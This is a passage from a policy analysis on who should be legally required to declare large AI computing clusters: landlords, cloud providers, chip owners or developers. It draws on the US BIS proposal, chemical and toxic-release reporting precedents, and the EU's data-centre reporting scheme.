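BIS itself described the duty in terms that don't appear in the legal test. Its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), said the rule applied to leading AI developers and cloud providers, and the law firm Locke Lord (2024) gave its clients the same summary. Two other law firms used different terms. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements* (2024) referred to "developers and owners" of models and clusters, and Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*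 (2024) referred to AI developers and "hardware providers".

These are one-line summaries, and the firms may not have meant to take a position. In the model case, though, the duty would fall on different companies depending on which summary is applied. Cloud provider A is covered if the duty falls on cloud providers but perhaps not if it falls on owners. The finance company owns hardware and provides it to A, so it fits the Baker Botts and Akin Gump descriptions but not BIS's.

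Dorsey (2024), another law firm, came closest to addressing the difficulty with possession. It noted that when a US company lets a foreign customer use a cluster to develop a model, the cluster might or might not be in the US company's possession. It expected companies to add contract terms to secure the data they needed for their reports.

The rule also depended more on who the company was than on where the chips were. A covered person could be a US citizen, a permanent resident, an entity organised under US law (including its foreign branches) or an individual located in the United States. A finance company incorporated in Ireland that owned chips in Texas would apparently not have been covered. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares For An AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024) took the definition to include foreign entities located in the United States, although the clause on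 location mentions only individuals. The firm also pointed out that the rule didn't mention the subsidiaries of US companies. A treaty register has to cover chips in the country regardless of who holds them, so its implementing law should start from the cluster's location.

Winston & Strawn doubted that the rule had much force. Wilful failure to answer a survey carried a maximum penalty of $10,000, a year in prison or both, and the proposal added no other penalties. Dorsey thought that BIS could also impose civil penalties. If only wilful failures are punishable, leaving "possess" undefined makes the rule especially hard to enforce, because a company that sincerely believed it did not possess the cluster would have a good defence.

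Industry groups that commented on the proposal mostly did not address this question. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, asked for reports once or twice a year and objected to sending sensitive data by email. CCIA also wanted less frequent reports, along with 60 days to answer questions and an exemption from freedom-of-information requests. Both thought that BIS's estimate of about 333 hours of work a year for each of 15 companies was too low. The groups most likely passed over the question because a few large technology companies expected to report in any case and cared more about the workload.

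The comment that dealt most directly with who should report came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, noted that AI companies often neither own nor directly control the chips on which they train. He proposed a chip registry with several sources:

- data centres or cloud providers would report the type and number of chips they held;
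- AI developers would report the hardware they used for covered training;
- chipmakers would report large sales and the identity of the buyers;
- US companies that possessed clusters would report large purchases and resales.

The list would let BIS compare one company's account with another's. But Chaudhry wrote of "data centers (or 'cloud providers')" as if they were the same companies. In a colocation hall, the building owner and the cloud provider are different companies, and the building owner doesn't have the chip records.

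MIRI (2024) also noticed that the four topics BIS had to cover in its questions all concerned AI models, such as who owned a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how the model had performed in safety tests. A cloud provider with a large cluster but no models of its own would have had little to report. MIRI recommended a fifth topic covering the location, capabilities, usage and security of clusters. Its suggested questions included ones about the links between chips, long-term electricity contracts and the share of time spent on training. MIRI didn't propose a declarant, and no single company in the model hall could answer all the questions.

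The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) objected to "ownership and possession", arguing that nobody may know who owns or possesses the weights of an open-source model with many contributors. Ownership and possession are easier to establish for clusters in one respect, because chips are physical objects with serial numbers, but the legal relationships around them can be just as complicated.

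Earlier, in January 2024, BIS had avoided the wording problem by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had itself identified as developing large models or planning to. An authority can choose respondents this way when it is looking for 15 well-known companies, but not when the threshold is 16 H100s and it wants to learn about clusters it doesn't know exist.

### After the executive order

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. Another order that month, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code, directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the rescinded one. That September, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) still listed the proposal by title, but BIS appears never to have issued a final version. The Defense Production Act remains law and could be another basis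 for such a rule.

Later federal measures have not filled the gap. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 called for a framework under which AI companies would disclose their models, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The framework concerns models and would not create a register of clusters.

The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, names the operator as declarant. Operators would report each year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on AI facilities above 50 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The bill covers any facility, or connected group of facilities, that houses AI infrastructure and exceeds the power limit. Because it applies to a building with a power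 supply, the "operator" of the 160-megawatt model hall would most naturally be the landlord. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027. If it lapses, its sponsors could reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses, which Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect to take a strong interest in AI.

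Export controls have also begun to put duties on data centres. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on remote access to AI chips by companies from China and other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters will need a licence to send chips to a data centre that gives such companies access to the computing power of more than about 750 H100s. Data centres must also investigate who owns or controls their customers, and operators that already serve these companies must obtain a licence within 90 days. The test therefore depends on providing access, which A and B do in the model hall. But the rule governs exports and customers, and doesn't require anyone to declare that a cluster exists.

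The Vanguard USA also reports a Malaysian plan to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. In a colocation hall, the tenants would usually know about the imports and the landlord would know about the power use.

### The chemical-weapons wording

BIS has more experience with declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for implementing laws. Part 711 of its Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations makes the "owner, operator, or senior management official" of a covered facility responsible for submitting the declaration. The regulations apply to facilities in the United States, except certain government sites, so foreign ownership does not exempt a facility.

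A facility can be a plant site, a plant or a single production unit. A plant site is a local group of plants "under one operational control" and their shared infrastructure, such as offices, utilities, waste treatment and warehouses. The treaty has nearly the same definition. Operational control therefore determines the site's boundary, and the list of responsible people applies to everything inside it.

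In a colocation hall, the result depends on which operations count. If running the building counts, the landlord controls the whole hall and there is one site. If running the chips counts, tenants A and B each have a site, and the power and cooling equipment they share would not clearly belong to either. A drafter who borrowed this definition would need to say that operational control means control of the AI hardware.

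The list of responsible people would cause more trouble. For A's chips, "owner" could mean the landlord or the finance company, while A is the operator and also employs the senior management official. The regulations don't rank owner, operator and official. This does little harm when one company owns and runs a chemical plant, because all three descriptions point to that company. In the model hall they point to three companies, and each could assume that another was filing.

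The chemical rules are a better guide to the AI developer's position. A plant may process materials that belong to a customer, but the people responsible for the plant still declare it. By analogy, A would declare its cluster even though the developer supplied the code and data. The comparison is weaker for bare-metal rental, where the developer controls the machines remotely, because a chemical plant's customer does not ordinarily control the reactor.

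The 1998 act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention separates filing from inspection. It requires written notice of an inspection to go to both the owner of the premises and the operator, occupant or agent in charge. A compute law could do the same, since inspectors will need the landlord to open the building even if the landlord is not the declarant.

### The landlord exemption in toxic-release reporting

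The Toxics Release Inventory is a public register of the toxic chemicals that US industrial facilities release or manage as waste. EPA's regulations for it explicitly address sites shared by several companies. The basic duty to report falls on both the owner and the operator of a facility. Only one of them needs to file, but if neither does, EPA holds both liable.

Section 372.38(e) of the regulations exempts an owner whose only interest in the facility is owning the real estate. Its example is an industrial park owner who leases space to manufacturers and has no other business interest in their operations. Under section 372.38(f), if two tenants operate on the site and have no common corporate or business interest, each treats its own establishment as a separate facility, applies the thresholds to it alone and files its own report. Common interests include partnerships, joint ventures and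 ownership of a controlling interest.

Under these rules, if the landlord in the model hall qualified for the exemption, A and B would file separately and the landlord would not file. But a colocation operator also sells services to its tenants, and may repair their machines for a fee. It could be argued that those services give it a business interest in the tenants' operations. Lancium's claim to the exemption would be even weaker at Childress, where it will also manage the facility. A compute law should list the services that a landlord can provide without losing the exemption.

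The finance company would be worse off than the landlord. EPA's definition of a facility includes equipment, so the finance company could count as an owner. The real-estate exemption would not help, because the finance company's interest is in the chips. If A failed to file, the authority could pursue the lessor even if it had never entered the hall. That would give the lessor a strong reason to check that A had filed, but a legislature should choose that outcome deliberately rather than copy it by accident.

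Separate filing is safer for pollution than for computing. The amounts that two factories release can be added together, and a link between their offices would not change the total. Linking two clusters of chips, however, can create one that can train a larger model. Sharing a customer would not give A and B a common corporate interest, so each would report 60,000 chips and neither would need to mention the link. A separate duty to report connections to another company's machines would close that gap.

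Applying the thresholds to each tenant would also exclude small tenants whose chips count towards a covered cluster in the same building under the MIRI draft. The toxic-release rules allow such omissions and exempt facilities with fewer than ten full-time employees. That exemption would be a serious mistake in a compute law, because a hall full of valuable chips may need very few staff.

### The chip owner without staff on site

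The finance company is a plausible declarant. It has a strong incentive to keep careful records of assets worth billions of dollars, and a chipmaker's sales records could confirm what it bought. A law based on legal title would also cover chips that had not yet been installed.

The main objection is that the finance company may be unable to tell whether it has anything to declare. Whether chips form a cluster depends on how they are connected or where they are located, and the finance company learns either fact only from A. Several lenders can also share title, or a subsidiary with no employees can hold it. Refinancing could change the declarant several times while A kept running the same machines.

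The US Superfund law makes owners and operators liable for cleaning up contaminated sites, but it excludes a lender that holds title mainly to secure a debt and doesn't take part in managing the site. The exclusion extends to some leases used as finance. The case for excluding a passive chip owner from a declaration duty is weaker, because filing a form costs far less than cleaning up a site. A declaration rule could still treat passive owners differently, by giving the finance company only a duty to supply information while A ran the chips, and the full duty if the company took them back.

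The law can't ignore owners altogether, because repossessed chips may have no operator. Suppose A goes bankrupt and the finance company moves the 60,000 chips to a warehouse. Nobody operates them there, but they still form a cluster under the MIRI draft's co-location test. A test based only on operation would leave the authority without a declarant when the chips were easiest to move.

### A possible definition of "operator"

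"Operate" fits the model hall better than the other five verbs, provided that the statute attaches it to the AI hardware and specifies which acts count. One workable wording would be:

> The operator of a cluster is the person who decides which AI chips are installed and connected in it and can grant or withdraw access to them, whether or not that person owns the chips or the building. If there is no such person, the owner of the chips is the operator.

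Under this definition, A and B are the operators of their own clusters. The landlord is not an operator, because it can cut the power but does not choose the chips or their users. A developer is the operator if it installs its own chips in a leased hall, but not if it rents bare-metal machines from A, because A still decides which machines are there and can end the rental. The finance company becomes the operator when the repossessed chips are in its warehouse.

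The definition depends on who makes the decisions, so that a contractor who installs servers on A's instructions does not become the declarant. Abilene is a difficult case because Oracle runs the site on OpenAI's behalf. If their contract lets OpenAI choose the chips and Oracle control access, neither company meets the whole definition. Adding the words "directly or through another person" would make OpenAI the operator if it could instruct Oracle on both matters. Without those words, Oracle could be the operator if it made the formal decisions itself. The drafter has to choose whether to include them, because otherwise each company could cite the same contract to show that the other was responsible.

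## European evidence on making the building operator report

Even when a contract leaves it unclear who operates the chips, as the one between Oracle and OpenAI might, it is usually clear who runs the building. A law could require the building operator to declare the cluster, which would avoid most of the argument over words like "operate" and "control".

The landlord has advantages in this role. Its building cannot move and needs planning permission and a grid connection, which leave records that an authority can check. The building also lasts much longer than the chips. Cloud providers A and B could replace all 120,000 H100s in the model hall while the landlord and the address stayed the same.

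The landlord also has a contract with every tenant. If twenty small companies each kept one eight-chip H100 server in the same hall, none would exceed the MIRI threshold of 16 H100s, but the draft's co-location test would treat their 160 chips as one cluster. Even if the tenants didn't know about one another, the landlord would know about all twenty, though not necessarily what was in their racks.

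A landlord required to declare a cluster would have to ask its tenants for much of the information, because it knows the tenants and their power supply but rarely their hardware. Since 2024, the European Union has had a similar requirement for data-centre operators to report on sustainability, including some facts about equipment that belongs to tenants.

### Who reports under the EU regulation

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires member states to make "owners and operators" of data centres publish certain information. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* then made operators alone responsible for reporting to a European database. It applies to centres whose installed IT equipment has a nominal power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. The first reports were due on 15 September 2024, and later ones are due by 15 May each year. Each report must name both the owner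 and the operator.

The regulation distinguishes three types of centre:

- In an enterprise data centre, one company runs the building and the equipment for its own needs.
- In a colocation data centre, the operator is a landlord whose customers install and manage their own equipment.
- In a co-hosting data centre, the operator provides the building and the IT equipment as a service, and customers run their own software on it.

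The model hall is a colocation centre, so the landlord would be the only one of the five companies to report. If A ran the same 60,000 chips in its own building, it would be a co-hosting operator and would report on them itself. A cloud provider's duty under the regulation therefore depends on whether it also runs the building. A provider with chips in both kinds of site would report on those in its own buildings and rely on landlords to report on the rest.

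The definition of a colocation customer would also cause a problem in a compute law. It covers a company that "owns and manages" equipment in the centre. A manages its chips but the finance company owns them, so neither clearly meets the definition. This matters little in the EU regulation, which gives customers no duties, but a law that copied the wording to impose duties on tenants could fail to cover any tenant with leased chips.

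The 500-kilowatt threshold is also about 24 times the MIRI draft's limit, since it corresponds to 49 H100 servers with 392 chips. The twenty small tenants in the earlier example would together draw only about 204 kilowatts. A threshold that matched the draft's limit would be about 20 kilowatts, which many ordinary server rooms exceed.

### Facts about tenants' equipment

The regulation lists 24 indicators. Eighteen concern energy and sustainability, and a landlord can get most of these from its own systems. Even the energy used by IT equipment is normally measured at the uninterruptible power supplies, which keep servers running when the mains fail. A colocation operator usually runs these supplies, so it can read the meter without asking its tenants.

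The other six indicators are the computing capacity of the servers, the capacity of the storage equipment, and four measures of data traffic. In a colocation centre, most of this information belongs to the tenants. The Commission seems to have expected difficulty here, because it gave colocation operators some relief:

- For the first two reporting periods, an operator that could not gather enough data on server and storage capacity could report what it had and estimate the share of the computer-room floor that its figures covered.
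- An operator may extrapolate its server and storage figures from equipment that accounts for at least 90% of the power demand of the new equipment.
- It may collect data from its customers, if necessary through an anonymous internal reporting system.

Extrapolation makes sense for statistics on energy efficiency, but it would be dangerous in a register of chips, because even a tenth of the model hall's servers hold 12,000 H100s, or 750 times the MIRI threshold. The floor-area rule would suit a register better. If B refused to answer, the landlord would have to disclose that its figures covered only part of the floor, and the authority could ask whose equipment filled the rest.

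The regulation also lets a landlord that cannot determine the nominal power demand of the installed equipment report the maximum IT load that the building can support, provided it indicates which figure it used. For the model hall the two figures would be close, at about 153 and 160 megawatts. If B had not yet moved in, the installed demand would fall by half, but the maximum load would still be 160 megawatts.

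None of these provisions obliges a tenant to cooperate. The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), which represents data-centre operators, pointed this out before the first deadline. In *EU Reporting Scheme for data centres Explained* (2024), it expected operators to have no problem reporting information about the site, because they already had it. But it warned that colocation operators had no access to data about servers, storage and traffic, and would have to change their relationship with customers to get it.

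### What operators reported in the first round

The results appear in the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which the consultancy EY prepared with two research institutes, AIT and Borderstep. Operators submitted reports for 2023 covering 770 data centres, about 35% of the estimated 2,199 in the EU. Six of the 27 member states supplied no usable reports, and five supplied only one or two each.

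The 35% is not a compliance rate, because nobody knew how many of the 2,199 centres exceeded 500 kilowatts. Of those that reported, 608 exceeded that level. No member state could supply a full count of its data centres either, so the study relied mainly on Data Center Map, a commercial directory to which operators submit entries voluntarily. It gives two different totals for Germany, 456 and 529. A government may not have a list of its large data centres, even though they are hard to hide. An authority that required landlords to declare them would have to compile one, for instance from grid connections, before it could tell who had failed to file.

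Many landlords reported. Colocation centres made up 54% of the data centres in the dataset, enterprise centres 29% and co-hosting centres 16%.

It is harder to tell whether colocation operators did worse than others. A sample table for Germany in the European Commission study shows reports from 60% of enterprise centres, 49% of colocation centres and 21% of co-hosting centres. If lack of access to tenants' data were the main obstacle, co-hosting operators, who run the servers themselves, should have reported at a higher rate than colocation operators. But the table assigns no type to 105 of the 335 German reports, which is enough to reverse the order.

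The table below shows how many reports contained usable data for selected indicators, averaged across the EU, and who would normally hold the data in a colocation centre.

| Indicator | Likely holder in a colocation centre | Usable data |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-room floor area | Landlord | 98.8% |
| Total energy consumption | Landlord | 96.9% |
| Energy used by IT equipment | Landlord | 96.3% |
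| Installed IT power | Tenants, but the landlord knows the building's limit | 93.9% |
| Energy from backup generators | Landlord | 78.1% |
| Average waste-heat temperature | Landlord | 73.2% |
| Server and storage capacity | Tenants | Not assessed |
| Data traffic | Tenants and network companies | Not assessed |

The two weakest results in the table concern the building's own equipment, so tenants are very unlikely to have caused them. The study covered indicators that were needed to calculate energy efficiency and raised no privacy concerns. It did not assess the six indicators about servers, storage and traffic.

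The first round could not properly test the capacity indicators, because operators had to report capacity only for servers and storage installed after the regulation took effect on 6 June 2024, and the first reports covered 2023. As EUDCA noted, operators could therefore leave out both capacity figures. Europe's published results are good evidence that landlords can report on their buildings, but they provide very little evidence about whether landlords can report on chips. A second technical report, *Assessment of Next Steps to Promote the Energy Performance and Sustainability* (2025), addressed the design of a rating scheme.

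### Late laws, unclear methods and misplaced duties

Some of the gaps arose from member states' failure to act rather than from the choice of declarant. According to *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention* (Dietrich, 2025), 21 member states had still not passed the necessary national legislation in early 2025. Three had not appointed the official who gives operators access to the database, so companies there could not report.

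The duty legally applied in every member state, because the delegated regulation takes effect without a national law. But it leaves penalties to the member states, and EUDCA concluded that a state without a national law probably had no penalty for failing to report. A compute treaty could have the same problem if states accepted the duty to declare but were slow to pass implementing laws.

The six states without usable reports account for only 173 of the 1,429 centres missing from the data, or 12%. Most of the missing centres were in countries where some operators reported. The lack of penalties, technical problems in the database and confusion about deadlines may explain part of this gap. Many of the missing centres may also have been too small to be required to report.

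Unclear methods made the submitted data less reliable. The average installed IT power was 17.1 megawatts, but the median was only 1.3. Equipment drawing 17.1 megawatts all year would use about 150 gigawatt-hours, nearly ten times the reported average for IT equipment. Some operators had probably entered the wrong unit. The study also divided each centre's energy use by its power to find how many hours it would have run at full load. The result was missing or implausible for 183 centres, and often exceeded the 8,760 hours in a year.

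Server capacity was even harder to report. The regulation measures it with a performance test designed for ordinary processors, which the European Commission study acknowledged might not capture servers with graphics processors, the kind of chip used for AI. A tenant reporting for itself would have had the same problem. A compute law could avoid some of this difficulty by requiring only the chip model and count.

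A third cause is that the duty to report fell on the wrong party. The study suggests that some colocation centres filed nothing because tenants controlled the data and confidentiality clauses prevented the landlord from sharing it. This explains incomplete reports better than missing ones, since a landlord without server data could still have reported the building's location and electricity use. In Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*, Simon Hinterholzer of Borderstep similarly said that colocation mainly affects IT data, while data on electricity and water are easier to obtain.

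### Tenants that refused

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and has about 100 members worldwide, gives the most detailed account of tenants' behaviour. It is an interested party because its members include operators that have to report. In an early 2025 briefing, it called the duty on colocation operators to collect tenants' data "unworkable in practice".

Some tenants refused to provide data on computing capacity and traffic, arguing that the law did not require them to. Some also rejected clauses requiring them to provide it, in existing and future contracts. When tenants did supply figures, the landlord could not check them.

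Jay Dietrich, the institute's research director for sustainability, added that hyperscalers were among the tenants refusing both the data and the clauses. He blamed concerns about confidentiality and "a mistaken belief" that compliance was the data-centre operator's responsibility alone. But the regulation imposes the duty only on operators, so the tenants' reading is reasonable. The landlord needs data that the tenant has no legal duty to give, and a hyperscaler renting a whole building is in a strong position to refuse.

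According to Dietrich, several hyperscalers went further and told landlords not to report anything about buildings where the hyperscaler was the only tenant. In such a building, the site's electricity use is effectively the tenant's. This seriously weakens the case for making the landlord report, because it suggests that a powerful tenant may stop a landlord from reporting even facts the landlord knows. Many large AI clusters occupy whole buildings, so the problem would arise often.

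These accounts are second-hand reports from unnamed operators, and neither document gives the number of refusals. They also have the same source, because Dietrich is the contact for the institute's briefing. The Commission's study supports the claim that contracts restrict what landlords can disclose, but it doesn't confirm that particular hyperscalers gave such instructions.

Confidentiality is partly a separate problem from who reports. The European Commission regulation requires authorities to keep data on individual centres secret, but the Netherlands published the 2024 reporting forms under a national law. Tenants in other countries feared that their data would be published too. They would still have that fear if they had to report the data themselves, so a compute law would need secure handling of the data whoever filed it.

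Direct reporting can also fail. The Uptime Institute found that Microsoft and Google had submitted incomplete or incorrect forms for data centres they owned and operated in the Netherlands, even though they needed no data from a landlord. Access to the data therefore doesn't guarantee a good report, though these examples don't show that cloud providers report worse than landlords.

Landlords may not try very hard either. One operator told Dietrich that it was considering sending tenants a general letter asking for data, hoping nobody would reply. The operator said this out of frustration, but a landlord that sent such a letter could claim to have asked, and the authority would still learn nothing. Equinix, a large colocation company, instructed its tenants to provide capacity data, but Dietrich says it defined the data incorrectly, asking how efficient the servers were instead of how much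 work they could do.

### Three proposals from industry

Industry groups agree that the present arrangement works badly for tenants' data but disagree on the remedy. The table compares their positions.

| Group | Main interest | Proposal | Who would answer for tenants' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUDCA | Data-centre operators | Have states strengthen tenant cooperation or protect colocation operators from penalties | The landlord, or possibly nobody |
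| Uptime Institute | Data-centre certification and advice | Make the companies that run the equipment report directly | The tenant |
| DIGITALEUROPE | Technology companies | Let landlords and tenants enter data on a secure shared platform | Probably still the landlord |

Protecting landlords from liability, as EUDCA suggests, would be fair to them, but it would not produce any data. If tenants had no duty to report the equipment and landlords faced no penalty, nobody would have a reason to report it.

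The Uptime Institute wants each company that runs IT equipment to report its computing capacity and data traffic directly to the EU database, listed by facility. It suggests a threshold of 200 or 250 kilowatts of rated equipment power. It argues that these companies own the data and should face the consequences of withholding it. It adds that equipment usually draws 40–60% of its rated power, so actual demand at the threshold would be 80–150 kilowatts.

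The proposal would suit a compute declaration quite well because it separates facts about the building from facts about the machines. In the model hall, the landlord would continue to report energy and cooling, while A and B would each report their own servers. But a tenant could have 19 H100 servers, with 152 chips, and still be below 200 kilowatts. Dietrich would also let tenants report under an anonymous identifier. That might be acceptable for energy statistics, but a state that had promised to open its clusters to inspection would need to know which company to contact.

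DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association, proposed that the Commission run a confidential platform for data-centre landlords and tenants. Both could enter information under the report's existing reference number without seeing each other's sensitive data. The landlord might also be able to nominate another company to enter data. The platform would ease concerns about trade secrets and let the authority compare the two sets of figures. It would not help if a tenant refused to use it, because nominating a company to enter data doesn't necessarily make that company legally responsible for it.

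DIGITALEUROPE also asked for at least a year to adapt once the platform existed, and for new centres to be exempt for their first 12 months of operation. These requests are easier to accept in energy reporting than in a compute law. In the model case, the developer finishes its training run in 45 days, so it could complete several runs before the hall appeared in any report.

The association would also drop the traffic indicators, which it considers a poor measure of energy efficiency. The criticism is reasonable, and removing them would spare landlords from reporting four of the six indicators that depend on other companies. But the same argument would not apply to a compute law, because large data flows between sites could be a sign of a training run spread across several clusters.

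### Germany's two kinds of operator

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of November 2023 distinguishes data-centre operators from operators of information technology, and requires both to have an energy or environmental management system. A colocation tenant can therefore have legal duties of its own in a building that another company runs. A compute law could use the same distinction to place duties directly on cloud providers and AI developers without treating them as the building's operators.

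Germany also had the highest reporting rate in the EU's first round, at 73%, followed by France at 50%. Germany already had a national law with penalties when most member states had neither, and its threshold is 300 kilowatts, so more centres had to report. Its high rate therefore should not be credited to the two kinds of operator. The Netherlands also had penalties, but its rate was 44%. These rates depend on the study's uncertain estimates of how many centres exist.

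Some German requirements are still based on the building's power capacity. EUDCA notes that the German threshold uses the centre's connected power, while the EU regulation uses the power demand of the installed equipment. According to DIGITALEUROPE, Germany also requires operators to report the maximum load the centre's backup power system is designed to support. DIGITALEUROPE recommends using the building's rated load throughout the EU so that figures are comparable. That would make reporting easier for landlords, but the figures would again not distinguish a half-empty hall from a full one.

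### The EU's 2026 revision

The European Commission has since proposed to amend the regulation and give each data centre a sustainability label. It released a first draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), in March. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* quotes the Commission as saying that the scheme would use data already reported and so place no extra burden on operators. The law firm observed that the existing reporting duties had caused difficulties over confidentiality.

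A revised draft followed on 2 July. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes it as still placing duties on the operators of centres at or above 500 kilowatts, and mentions no transfer of duties to tenants. Smaller centres, and those still under design or construction, could take part voluntarily. When the summary was written, the draft still had to pass scrutiny by member states and the European Parliament.

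The July draft would move the measurement of IT equipment's energy use to each rack, which could make landlords more dependent on their tenants. In a colocation hall, the landlord may own the rack's meter, or the tenant may have brought its own racks and power strips. If the landlord cannot read the meter, this indicator, which 96% of centres managed to report, would join those that need the tenant's help. But a landlord that could read the meter would find dense AI hardware easier to recognise.

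According to Linklaters, the Commission would have to review the scheme by the end of 2028 and consider adding indicators for IT equipment performance and introducing partial certification or auditing of the reported data. If the EU adds performance indicators without changing who reports, colocation operators will need even more information about machines they don't run.

### The same objection to incident reporting

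Colocation operators raised a similar complaint about NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, which requires companies in important sectors to report significant incidents. In its *Feedback on the draft implementing regulation on Cybersecurity risk management*, the association EUDCA objected to a draft rule that would make data-centre providers report when a digital security failure had compromised data.

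EUDCA argued that a colocation operator might never learn of such an incident, because it has no access to its customers' servers and could not force a customer to tell it. EUDCA asked the Commission to use the 2024 regulation's separate definition of a colocation centre and exempt these operators from that part of the duty. It accepted that operators could track most of the other kinds of incident in the draft, but wanted them to report only the severe ones.

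EUDCA has an interest in reducing its members' duties, but its position is more credible because it divides responsibility the same way under both laws and accepts responsibility for what its members can observe. Under a compute law, the same division would require the landlord to report that a tenant had removed several truckloads of equipment, but not that the tenant had changed what its chips were computing.

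### What a landlord could declare for the model hall

A short declaration by the landlord would avoid most of the problems in the European scheme. For the model hall, it would list the exact address, the 160 megawatts of IT power, the names of A and B, and the space and power that each one rents. The landlord could take all of this from its own contracts. The EU's location field identifies only the municipality, which would not be precise enough.

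The landlord would also update the declaration when a tenant arrived or left, or when it installed a cable between two tenants' areas. It would not give the number of chips or their serial numbers unless the law also required the tenants to supply this information. The duty to name tenants would have to override any contract that promised them anonymity, particularly where one hyperscaler occupied the whole building.

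This would preserve the landlord's main advantage, that it knows everyone who has equipment in the hall, without making it guess what is in the racks. The authority would know to ask A and B about their hardware and would notice if only one of them replied.

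## Making the cloud provider or the AI developer declare

A landlord's short declaration would give the authority the names of cloud providers A and B, but not the number or type of their chips. A company that knows the hardware has to supply those facts. The main candidates are the cloud provider, which runs the chips, and the AI developer, which rents them.

### The case for the cloud provider

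A cloud provider already records most of the hardware facts for repairs and billing, and continues to do so as its customers change.

The provider can also act on what it knows by refusing a customer or cutting one off. Heim and colleagues therefore argue that providers should act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. They compare providers to airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse them boarding, and to banks, which must keep records and check who their customers are. They want these duties to complement the rules for developers.

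An authority would also deal with fewer companies. In the model hall, two providers account for all 120,000 chips, while B alone might have thousands of customers.

Providers already identify some of their customers, but not necessarily all of them. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the developer would pay about $130 million to rent A's 60,000 chips for 45 days, and A would certainly want to know who was paying. But renting sixteen H100s would cost about $770 a day, and a stranger could pay that by credit card.

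### How the US proposal of January 2024 defined a provider

The US Department of Commerce proposed duties of this kind for cloud providers in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), before its proposal on reporting clusters. The earlier proposed rule covered "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), meaning computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice. Providers would have had to identify their foreign customers and report some AI training.

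A provider was any "United States person" that offered such a service. The proposal applied this test as follows:

- Bare-metal rental counted, as did the rental of part of a machine.
- A US reseller counted as a provider in its own right, though it could adopt its supplier's identification procedures by agreement.
- A foreign reseller did not count, but its US supplier had to make it identify its customers. If the reseller failed to fix a problem, the supplier had to end the relationship within 30 days.
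- A US provider's foreign subsidiary did not count.

Providers would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would also have had to identify any individual who owned at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. The remaining requirements would not have applied to an account once the provider had established that the customer and its owners were all American.

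The provider would also have had 15 days to report a transaction that let a foreign customer train a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. The report would have given the expected number of operations, the dates of the run, the type of chip and the customer's security practices, but not the number of chips or their location. A provider aware of a high probability that such a transaction had occurred would have counted as knowing about it, so it could not have escaped the duty by deliberately not looking.

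In the proposal's colocation example, a US company trains a model for a foreign client, using equipment in a building that belongs to another company. The US company must report the training, but the building's owner does not have to.

Commerce appears never to have issued a final rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The proposal's customer checks rely on an order President Trump signed in January 2021, but its training reports depended on Executive Order 14110, which he later rescinded.

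### Objections to the provider's duties

Several industry groups objected that providers do not have the information. BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, said that contracts and privacy measures often prevent providers from seeing customers' data, so they could not report, for example, whether someone had stolen a customer's model. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comments on Bureau of Industry and Security* added that customers were extremely unlikely to give providers confidential information about their models for a report to the US government.

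These groups speak for companies that would have had to do the work, but they are right that a provider cannot know a customer's purpose or security practices unless the customer discloses them. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, went too far in saying that providers have no way of knowing when a customer is training an AI model, because billing and power data can reveal many large runs. A provider can also count its own chips without seeing its customers' work.

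BSA and the US-China Business Council also saw a conflict with the Stored Communications Act. This federal law bars companies that store or process customers' data from giving customer records to the government, with exceptions such as a subpoena or the customer's consent. The conflict was serious for Commerce because a regulation cannot override a statute, but Congress could write an exception into an implementing law. The problem would also be smaller for a cluster register, because a cloud provider's list of its own chips is not a customer record, although its customers' names would be.

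Another objection was that the rules could drive foreign developers to providers outside the United States. For this reason, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wanted to delay the training reports until allied countries had adopted similar rules, though they supported the customer checks. The US-China Business Council expected Chinese providers such as Huawei and Alibaba to benefit.

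A treaty would largely resolve this objection, because each participating state would register every cluster on its territory, whatever the provider's nationality. A foreign subsidiary's chips in Ireland, for example, would appear in the Irish register. Customers could still move to a country outside the treaty, but they could do that no matter which company had to declare.

Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, doubted that identity checks would stop serious attackers, who can use false names or stolen accounts. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on the "customers" field. But even if a customer lied to A about who it was, A's declaration would still list the right chips at the right address.

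### Resale chains

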